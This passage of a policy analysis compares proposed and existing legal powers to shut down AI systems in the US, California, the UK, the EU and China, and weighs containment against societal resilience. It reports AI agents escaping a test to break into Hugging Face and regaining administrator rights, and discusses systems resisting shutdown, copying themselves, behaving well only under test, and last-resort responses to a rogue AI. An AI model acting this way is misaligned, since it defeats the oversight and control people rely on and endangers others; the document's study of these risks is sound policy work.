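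Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the $20 million fine would soon ruin it. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine for some time. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a large company would find a court order harder to ignore than a fine.

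### Testing the bill on the July attack

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

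OpenAI could argue that the agents were still taking the test when they entered Hugging Face's servers. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could accept either argument.

The exemption is useful because testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and without it the companies that tested most would have the most incidents to report. Lawmakers could keep that benefit while exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

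The bill would also not have covered most of the agents, because they ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, which had no outside customers and earned no revenue. An order covering only GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, would have left those agents running. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the attack to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. In that comparison, the bill is like a safety law that applies only to aircraft carrying passengers.

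The revenue test creates a similar problem for new products. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June, because Fable had earned nothing in 2025. If it applies to a company's whole family of models, the bill probably would have covered Fable. The department could settle this by rule, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

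The bill would mostly not cover open-weight models. Publishing a file for download is probably not a "similar mechanism" to an API or hosted service, because the developer has no control over how people use the file. A cloud provider that earned $500 million from selling access to an open-weight model could be covered. An order could then stop that service, but not a copy running on someone's laptop.

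The bill's reporting rule would have been slow and would not have helped the victims directly. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, far longer than OpenAI took to tell Hugging Face. The reports would go to the Department of Homeland Security, and companies would have to notify users only after an emergency order. After the Medicare intrusion, the Australian government would have depended on American officials to pass the report on.

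### California's layered plan

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the state's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to build in the ability to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The next year he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

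CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that that law requires companies to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so the July attack probably did not qualify. On 18 September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for stronger proposals, including a way to require a kill switch. The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November.

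It proposes three layers of protection:

1. **The developer acts first.** Each large developer would prepare a containment protocol with its cloud providers. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes protocols that cover stopping a model's training, disabling its agents and restricting access to it.
2. **Outsiders test the protocol.** Independent technical organisations would check regularly that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.
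3. **The state can order a shutdown.** Officials would step in only if the danger was grave and the developer could not or would not contain it.

The second layer addresses a weakness in the federal bill, which would require a shutdown capability but require an audit only after an emergency order. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether agents that can escape their limits could also turn off a kill switch. The best way to find out is a drill in which an auditor names a model without warning, asks the company to halt every running copy and times how long it takes. Such a drill before the July attack might have revealed how slowly OpenAI could halt a model.

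The value of such tests depends on who runs them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories they want to keep working with, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The California report therefore recommends that the state license auditors and have the power to revoke their licences. It also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to developers, so that developers do not choose their own.

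An order under the third layer would take effect immediately, before any court review. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Turkish news agency Anadolu, says that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The developer could ask a judge to suspend the order. Afterwards, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

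California could act earlier than the Department of Homeland Security could under H.R. 9917, because it would not have to wait for an incident, but its power would cover fewer harms. Existing state law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or damage. Neither Grok's images of real people nor a typical invoice fraud would have met that test.

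The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent. If the wider reporting duty had applied in June, and OpenAI's staff had recognised the alert of 27 June as a critical incident, the company might have had to report it by the 29th, 12 days before its agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. A short deadline means officials receive reports before a company understands the cause, so they need to accept later corrections.

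### Where the American proposals stood in December

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted a vote before the Congress ended on 3 January. If the bill did not pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it. He would be in a stronger position then, because he joins the leadership of the new House Democratic majority in January. But President Trump had described calls to slow AI development as a "conspiracy", so he might veto the bill.

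In California, Governor Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). But KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) quotes the legislative expert Chris Micheli as saying that the new Legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then recess until 4 January. Micheli thought a special session before then was unlikely.

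According to Wolffe (2026), *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, Newsom announced on 1 December that he would use his existing powers to issue an executive order the following week, so that state agencies could start the administrative work before any law passed. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

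A federal law could still limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, circulated a summary under which state laws stricter than the federal one would instead remain in force. Under the original wording, California might lose the reports and audits that officials would need to decide when to use a shutdown power.

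If both systems were kept, California could order a San Francisco company to stop a model that federal agencies were using, or the federal government could ask for a mild restriction while California demanded a full stop. The two governments would need to agree in advance whose order the company should follow first.

### The UK, the EU and China

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, as it did with Fable 5 before its launch, and has no power to withdraw one. To do that, ministers would have to use broader laws. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could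 probably use them to close a data centre, but they did not use this part of the Act even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, offered a more practical route. As introduced, it would have brought large data centres under cyber regulation and let ministers direct regulated companies to act against threats to national security. This power would help most against a dangerous system running in Britain. The leading American models run largely on servers abroad, so British ministers would usually depend on the developer or the US government to restrict them.

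The EU has the most specific power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

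The Commission will probably use this power slowly. It can evaluate a model and open a structured dialogue with the developer before demanding anything. That process suits a persistent fault better than an attack in progress. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the July attack would raise much the same question under the Act as under H.R. 9917.

A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines to the EU law. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to make a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Meta refused to sign in 2025, which the Commission cannot fine it for, though it can still fine Meta for breaking the Act.

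China requires generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before opening to the public. Officials therefore know who runs each service and which model it uses. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter. The regulator can also have domestic companies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. In an emergency, the national government can approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area.

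China's registration system exists largely to control speech, and the assessment covers political content as well as safety. Registration applies to services, so it does little about the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. Chinese authorities have also begun to plan for a loss of control over AI. A government-backed framework from September 2025 recommended that people keep the ability to step in and halt an AI system in an extreme situation, but this is guidance, not law.

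| Government | Position in early December 2026 | What officials could order | When they could order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | H.R. 9917 in committee in late November | Restriction or shutdown of a covered system | After an incident outside testing |
| California | Recommendations only | Immediate halt of a model | On compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control, if the developer fails to act |
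| United Kingdom | General emergency law in force | Temporary measures, for at most 30 days | In an urgent emergency that existing law cannot deal with |
| European Union | AI Act powers in force | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | When necessary and appropriate, probably after an evaluation |
| China | Registration rules in force | Correction, suspension or blocking of a service | When a provider breaks the rules |

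### Should cooperation be voluntary or compulsory?

A willing company can act faster without a government order. Amazon cut off Fable 5 because Anthropic asked it to, and Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems without consulting anyone. Under H.R. 9917, officials would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult two other senior officials before they could begin to act.

A legal power to give orders saves time when the company disagrees, as Anthropic did in June. A duty to prepare might save more time, because it would also help a willing company find every copy of a model, which OpenAI struggled to do in July.

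#### Will companies be candid?

Compulsory reporting gives officials information that a company would prefer to keep private, but it also makes lawyers more careful about what the company writes down. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, warns companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

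In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI had published a detailed technical report on the July attack. Whether or not California wins, the lawsuit may lead companies to publish less about future failures.

Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports from American pilots about mistakes and near misses. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. H.R. 9917 takes a small step in this direction. It would keep the reports from public disclosure and make the department consider, when setting a fine, whether the company had disclosed the violation itself. The California Legislature also exempted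 reports under Senate Bill 53 from public-records law.

Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether officials responded sensibly, so it should cover the technical details and the fact that a company came forward, but not the existence of a shutdown order. Employees are another source of information. The California report recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former staff, who have less to fear from an employer than current employees do.

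#### Could officials abuse the power?

A government that can switch off an AI system could use that power against a company it dislikes. Some people suspected the US government of this in June, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that the lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified.

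H.R. 9917 settles the first question by naming the Department of Homeland Security. It deals with the others less well, because "loss of control" could describe almost any unexpected behaviour, and the same department would both give the order and hear the first appeal. California's requirements for compelling evidence and the least restrictive measure would protect companies better, as would its provision for lifting the order.

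The danger exists even without a law, because officials can already use export controls or put pressure on a company in private. A statute with a report to Congress and a right of appeal would give companies more protection than they had with Fable, as long as officials used it. But H.R. 9917 would not repeal the export-control power, so an administration could still use that power if it found the new procedure inconvenient. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to shut down an American company's model on safety grounds.

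#### What about companies that refuse?

Voluntary arrangements are least effective with the companies that most need them. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated can leave an agreement, and one that never signed isn't bound by it. A legal duty stops both from gaining customers while a more cautious competitor pauses, but only within the country and only if the law's threshold covers them. A small company that rents its computing and serves criminals would fall well below the $500 million threshold in H.R. 9917, and California's plan is also aimed at large developers.

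A legal duty is hard to enforce against a foreign company such as DeepSeek, however large the fine. To act against one, officials need advance arrangements with domestic cloud providers, app stores and internet providers, including a contact who answers at night and an agreed form of evidence. H.R. 9917 would not create these arrangements, because its emergency orders apply only to the covered company. A cloud provider asked to cut off a foreign developer would have to decide for itself whether its contract allowed that, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military.

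## What the cases share, and whether safety plans can rely on containment

The table compares the main cases, ordered roughly from the most complete containment to the least. Time to detect runs from the start of the harm until someone able to act knew of it. Time to act runs from then until the main measure took effect.

| Case | Who held the lever | Did they cooperate? | Time to detect | Time to act | Share of copies reached | Cost to bystanders |
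|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Regulators and airlines | Yes | 132 days, at the second crash | 8 days | All 387 | Lost flights, for 20 months in the United States |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic and its distributors | Only when ordered | 2 to 3 days | Under 5 hours after the order | Apparently all | Every customer, for almost 3 weeks |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Yes | About 3 days | About 2 days | All of ChatGPT | Other improvements lost |
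| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Yes | 8 days | 5½ hours for the first test runs, 10 days for the last version | All known versions | Little |
| Takata air bags | Dealers and car owners | Many owners did not | Years | 12 years so far | About 88% | A visit to a dealer |
| RubyGems flood | RubyGems | Yes | 6 days | Under 2 days | The main flood, but the agents returned | No new accounts for 4 days |
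| Storm-2139 | Microsoft and the robbed customers | Yes | Unclear | At least 53 days | Microsoft's keys only | Customers had to install new keys |
| Grok's images of real people | X and xAI | In part, under pressure | Days | About 2 weeks | Some routes stayed open | Two countries lost Grok for 2 to 3 weeks |
| Civitai | Payment processor | Yes | Unclear | A few weeks | New uploads, not downloaded models | All customers who paid by card |
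| DeepSeek in Italy | DeepSeek and the app stores | App removed, order ignored | About 2 weeks | 2 days to the order | New app downloads only | New users lost the app |
| Israeli military unit | Microsoft | Yes | About 3 years | 50 days | Microsoft's services, probably after the data had moved | None reported |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway and Hugging Face | Runway only | Over a year | About 8 months | One listing of many | Some software broke |

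Control over the copies mattered more than the effort put into removing them. In the first four rows, an operator or a national register could account for nearly every copy. In the last few rows, the firm that acted controlled only one supplier, one listing or one app store, and users could go elsewhere. RubyGems and Microsoft could block an account or a key within hours, but the attackers could get another.

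Two cases don't fit this pattern. OpenAI owned every copy of its research model and still needed ten days to halt the last one. Civitai's payment processor controlled no copies of any model, but it got the site to change its rules because Civitai had few other processors it could use.

In about half of the cases, the firm that could act learned of the harm from outsiders, such as a business partner, journalists or university researchers. A government that cannot monitor AI systems itself can therefore still speed up detection by giving outsiders somewhere to report harm and passing their reports to the firms that can act.

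Fast measures were usually blunt, like the withdrawal of Fable from every customer, but RubyGems acted both quickly and precisely by closing only new registrations.

The cases are a poor sample of the dangers that AI safety plans mainly address. They include only incidents that became public, and none of the AI cases involved mass casualties or a system that its developer could not stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) observed that AI companies had so far restricted access to their models only over comparatively minor incidents. The 2026 cases were more serious, but they still tested containment only under fairly easy conditions.

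### Why some plans count on containment

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why tests before release will miss some dangers. Testing methods are still immature, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can try. Some harms appear only when the model interacts with other software, other organisations or real attackers, and others take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

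A released model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, because people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical incidents, a developer raises the hourly limit on prompts, which makes autonomous agents built on the model practical for the first time. Some users then set agents to steal trade secrets. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers. Testing before release would probably have missed this danger, because it came from the later decision to raise the limit.

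GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI noticed only in public use, is a milder real example.

A developer that can correct its model after release can accept more uncertainty when releasing it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that a higher risk threshold is acceptable for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because the provider can limit access, watch for misuse and close accounts. They add that this control is less complete than it looks, since customers who are allowed to train a hosted model further can override its safeguards. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes the open-weight GLM models.

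Containment can also give everyone else time to prepare before a dangerous ability spreads. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that an ability is very expensive to develop the first time and then becomes much cheaper to copy. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. A government that tried to keep such an ability from everyone indefinitely would have to watch more people every year, and would still fail.

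Toner calls the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the best ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' defensive abilities into common software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She supports modest delays in the spread of a capability, which lengthen the buffer, and tests that show which abilities are coming.

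Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones have shrunk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that it is at most a few months.

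Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Restricting access to models relies on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made them much cheaper to train could defeat it. Defences spread across hospitals, power companies and software makers don't share that weakness.

Their main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The authors admit that the early internet first went through a bad period when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

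*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called for more attention to adaptation as a complement to limiting what models can do. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had made societal resilience a fourth research area, beside risk assessment, safer development and control, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. They report that new models had raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone repairs them before attackers have similar models.

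Containment is much more useful when combined with resilience. Keeping a dangerous hosted model offline for three months gives a power company three months to strengthen its defences, but if the company does nothing, the shutdown only delays an attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that American efforts at resilience have been disappointing because they need legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Restricting a company takes one order, and the company bears the cost. Officials may therefore stop a model and treat the problem as solved.

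Another argument for planning a response is that accidents will happen whatever checks are in place. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small failures in complex, closely connected systems combine in ways that nobody can foresee. Jackson expects AI agents to add to such failures. He argues that a country that recovers cheaply could in time gain more from AI than one that developed it first. His scenarios are hypothetical, so they support preparing for accidents but don't show how much a country would gain from preparing.

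### Why others think it is too weak

Open-weight models are the clearest problem for containment. Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they publish them, though they can keep a model closed and publish its weights later. Takedowns reduce the number of copies only if they remove them faster than people make new ones. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-equipped attacker could get out of it after further training, not by how it behaves on release.

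For models in the middle of its risk scale, the framework recommends steps short of full publication, such as offering the model through an API or giving the weights only to approved researchers. It cites Z.ai's own GLM-5.3, which security partners examined before the company published the weights. Altered versions without the safeguards were on Hugging Face by early October, so the staged release delayed this but did not prevent it. If a published model later turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the framework offers only responses by the wider community. This admission is more credible because Z.ai's business depends on open models.

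Containment can also be too slow. If an attack starts on 10 computers and doubles every six hours, it will have reached 160 computers after a day and 2,560 after two, so stopping it after one day instead of two prevents about 94 per cent of the damage. But if the attacker wants one file and copies it in the first hour, stopping the attack after one day instead of two makes no difference to the theft.

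Containment therefore suits harms that build up or repeat, such as fraud, harassment and bad advice from a chatbot. It does little against harms that are complete the first time they happen, such as the theft of a secret or the release of a pathogen. Only slowing the attacker before the first success helps against these, and most of the catastrophes that safety plans address are closer to this kind.

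Toner accepts part of this objection. She writes that she would not like our chances if several new dangers arrived within a few years, and that a single gap might be too short for the necessary repairs. She also does not expect adaptation to deal with AI systems that act against people.

The gap also helps less in countries that cannot use it to adapt. *Will AI Resilience Protect Developing Nations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the developing world lacks the institutions to adapt to powerful unsecured AI by 2030. When an American or Chinese developer releases a model because its own country can cope with it, the model also becomes available in countries that are unable to.

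Finally, people who are able to stop or limit a system may choose not to. Besides losing customers, a company that restricts its own model faces reputational and legal risks, according to O'Brien and colleagues. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that competition and mistaken assumptions can lead people to put advanced AI into high-stakes jobs with wide permissions, which makes society more vulnerable.

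Cost is less of a deterrent when someone else bears it, as with the June order. Staff may also hold back from intervening because they misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's staff did that month when they let a suspicious test continue.

### Systems that resist being stopped

So far the difficulty has come from people and firms. Future AI systems might also interfere with shutdown or copy themselves to other machines. Containment assumes that an operator's commands work and that the operator knows where every copy is. Interfering with shutdown would undermine the first assumption, and self-copying would undermine the second. A hosted model that had copied itself widely would pose much the same problem as an open-weight one, and its copies might also try to avoid discovery.

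In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University distinguishes this case from accidental loss of control. If an accident happens because, for example, many agents interact faster than people can follow, disconnecting them from each other ends the problem. He recommends that firms and governments install automatic cut-offs in advance, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, and thinks this could be done soon with little political difficulty.

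A system that works against its operators adapts to what they do, so he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures that officials authorise one at a time. He adds that responders must remove the system before lifting the restrictions, or it will start again. In a small example of this, OpenAI's agents regained administrator rights in July using access material left by earlier agents.

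RAND's 2025 study of preparedness for loss of control found weaknesses at every stage:

- In detection, governments and companies do not agree on which abilities or warning signs matter. They rely mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test.
- In escalation, companies have no clear threshold for treating a problem as an emergency.
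- In containment, ordinary security tools such as firewalls may be insufficient, and measures may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

The study recommends a shared definition of loss of control, better tracking of computing resources, protection for employees who report dangers, and regular exercises. OpenAI's handling of the early signs in May and June 2026 confirmed the first two weaknesses. The third remains largely untested, since the July agents obtained administrator accounts but did not stop OpenAI from shutting them down.

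*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, so attribution had to come first. Many thought existing capabilities were insufficient, and some thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue system had already spread as far as the scenario assumed. These are opinions from a role-playing exercise, but in some real cases too, officials or firms had to establish who was responsible before they could act on the source.

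### Last-resort options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures the United States could take quickly and alone if a hostile AI system had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He did not find any of them reliable.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would shield much of the equipment, perhaps especially in data centres. The pulse might do more harm to the electricity grid, which people would need in order to respond. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

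A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage, but the internet has no central switch. Vermeer looked at three ways to attempt one:

- Large network operators could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
- The 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's naming system could switch it off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, so this is more feasible. Stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable system could connect by numerical address instead.
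- Engineers could disconnect the places where networks meet and the undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 such places and over 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Any of these would disrupt banking, public safety and other services that depend on the internet. Even a complete shutdown would only stop the system from spreading and coordinating. Responders would still have to remove it from every machine and organise this without the internet.

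The third measure is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the hostile system for computing power or find and delete it. Vermeer considers this the most likely of the three to work, but no such program exists to test. A program with enough freedom to defeat the hostile system might itself be hard to control.

Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, which he says would probably be better whenever responders know where the system is. An accurate list of the system's copies and the machines they run on is therefore more useful than any of his three options. He also concludes that governments should agree on joint plans before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is risky and probably not enough. Since good tools are lacking, he considers prevention the most important task.

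Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, is more hopeful about preparation. He argues that better engineering, such as fitting power plants with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, could turn some situations from hopeless into extremely costly. He also wants reserves of food, medicine and electricity, so that officials would be less afraid to order a large shutdown. Nobody has tested either idea at the scale he proposes, but reserves would also be useful in a war or a natural disaster.

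### How much weight each side gives containment

Nobody in this debate relies on containment alone. O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed argument for it, treat it as a contingency plan in case checks before release fall short. They accept the engineering principle that designing out a hazard is better than responding to an accident. Bengio and colleagues also want several layers of protection, because any one may fail.

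Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan give less weight than others to restricting access, before or after release. They value it mainly as a way to gain time, and focus more on society's defences. Kapoor and Narayanan see some use in voluntary testing before release because it can give defenders a head start, but they worry that compulsory controls would keep expanding. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, takes a middle position. It argues that there is a narrow window for preparation while threats are still limited, and that preparation must reinforce efforts to govern the technology, not replace them.

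Tse and colleagues' answer depends on the type of model, and for open weights they rely almost entirely on protections put in place before release. Vermeer gives prevention the most weight, but he is writing about a system that has already spread worldwide. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, similarly said that containment becomes infeasible once dangerous capabilities spread.

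Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people picturing different harms. A flattering chatbot on its developer's servers and a hostile system on a million computers need different plans. People actually disagree about how far a developer may relax its checks on a hosted model because it expects to be able to withdraw it. The cases justify some relaxation for faults that users can see and that do limited harm each time, but not when a single failure could be catastrophic.

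### Measurements that could settle more of the dispute

Better evidence would change how much weight containment deserves, and most of it is within reach.

Timed shutdown drills would test whether developers can withdraw hosted models quickly, as long as the auditor also recorded what share of the running copies the developer found. If developers regularly stopped every copy within an hour, a safety plan could reasonably rely on withdrawal. If they took ten days, as OpenAI did, regulators would have reason to demand stricter checks before release, even for hosted models.

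Detection needs a separate test, because a drill starts after somebody has raised the alarm. Independent testers could plant simulated misuse among real traffic and count how much of it the developer notices. Axios reports that in one early test, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

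The important comparison for Toner's argument is between how long open-weight models take to match a particular dangerous ability and how long hospitals, utilities and software makers take to protect themselves against it. If open models match an ability in six months and the average hospital needs nine to repair the flaws it exposes, the repairs come three months too late. Averaging the delays across all abilities would hide this.

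Customers could measure the disruption a shutdown would cause by switching off a model for an hour, then for a day, and noting what stops working. The results would show officials which restrictions they could safely order. Broader resilience is harder to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes first defining the outcome of interest, such as resilience to a forecast shock, and then identifying the capacities that should influence it.

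Investigators would also have to agree on which event to count from, because each starting point gives a different impression of how well containment worked. An August article from the office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), says OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days. That roughly matches the period in Hugging Face's timeline, but OpenAI's alert came eight days after the first theft, and its staff had seen agents reaching the internet in May.

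Even with better measurement, drills test only a willing company and a system that does not resist, usually with staff who know that a drill may come. A perfect score would be little evidence that a government could stop a stolen copy of the weights, a developer abroad that ignores the order, or a system that hides from the people looking for it.
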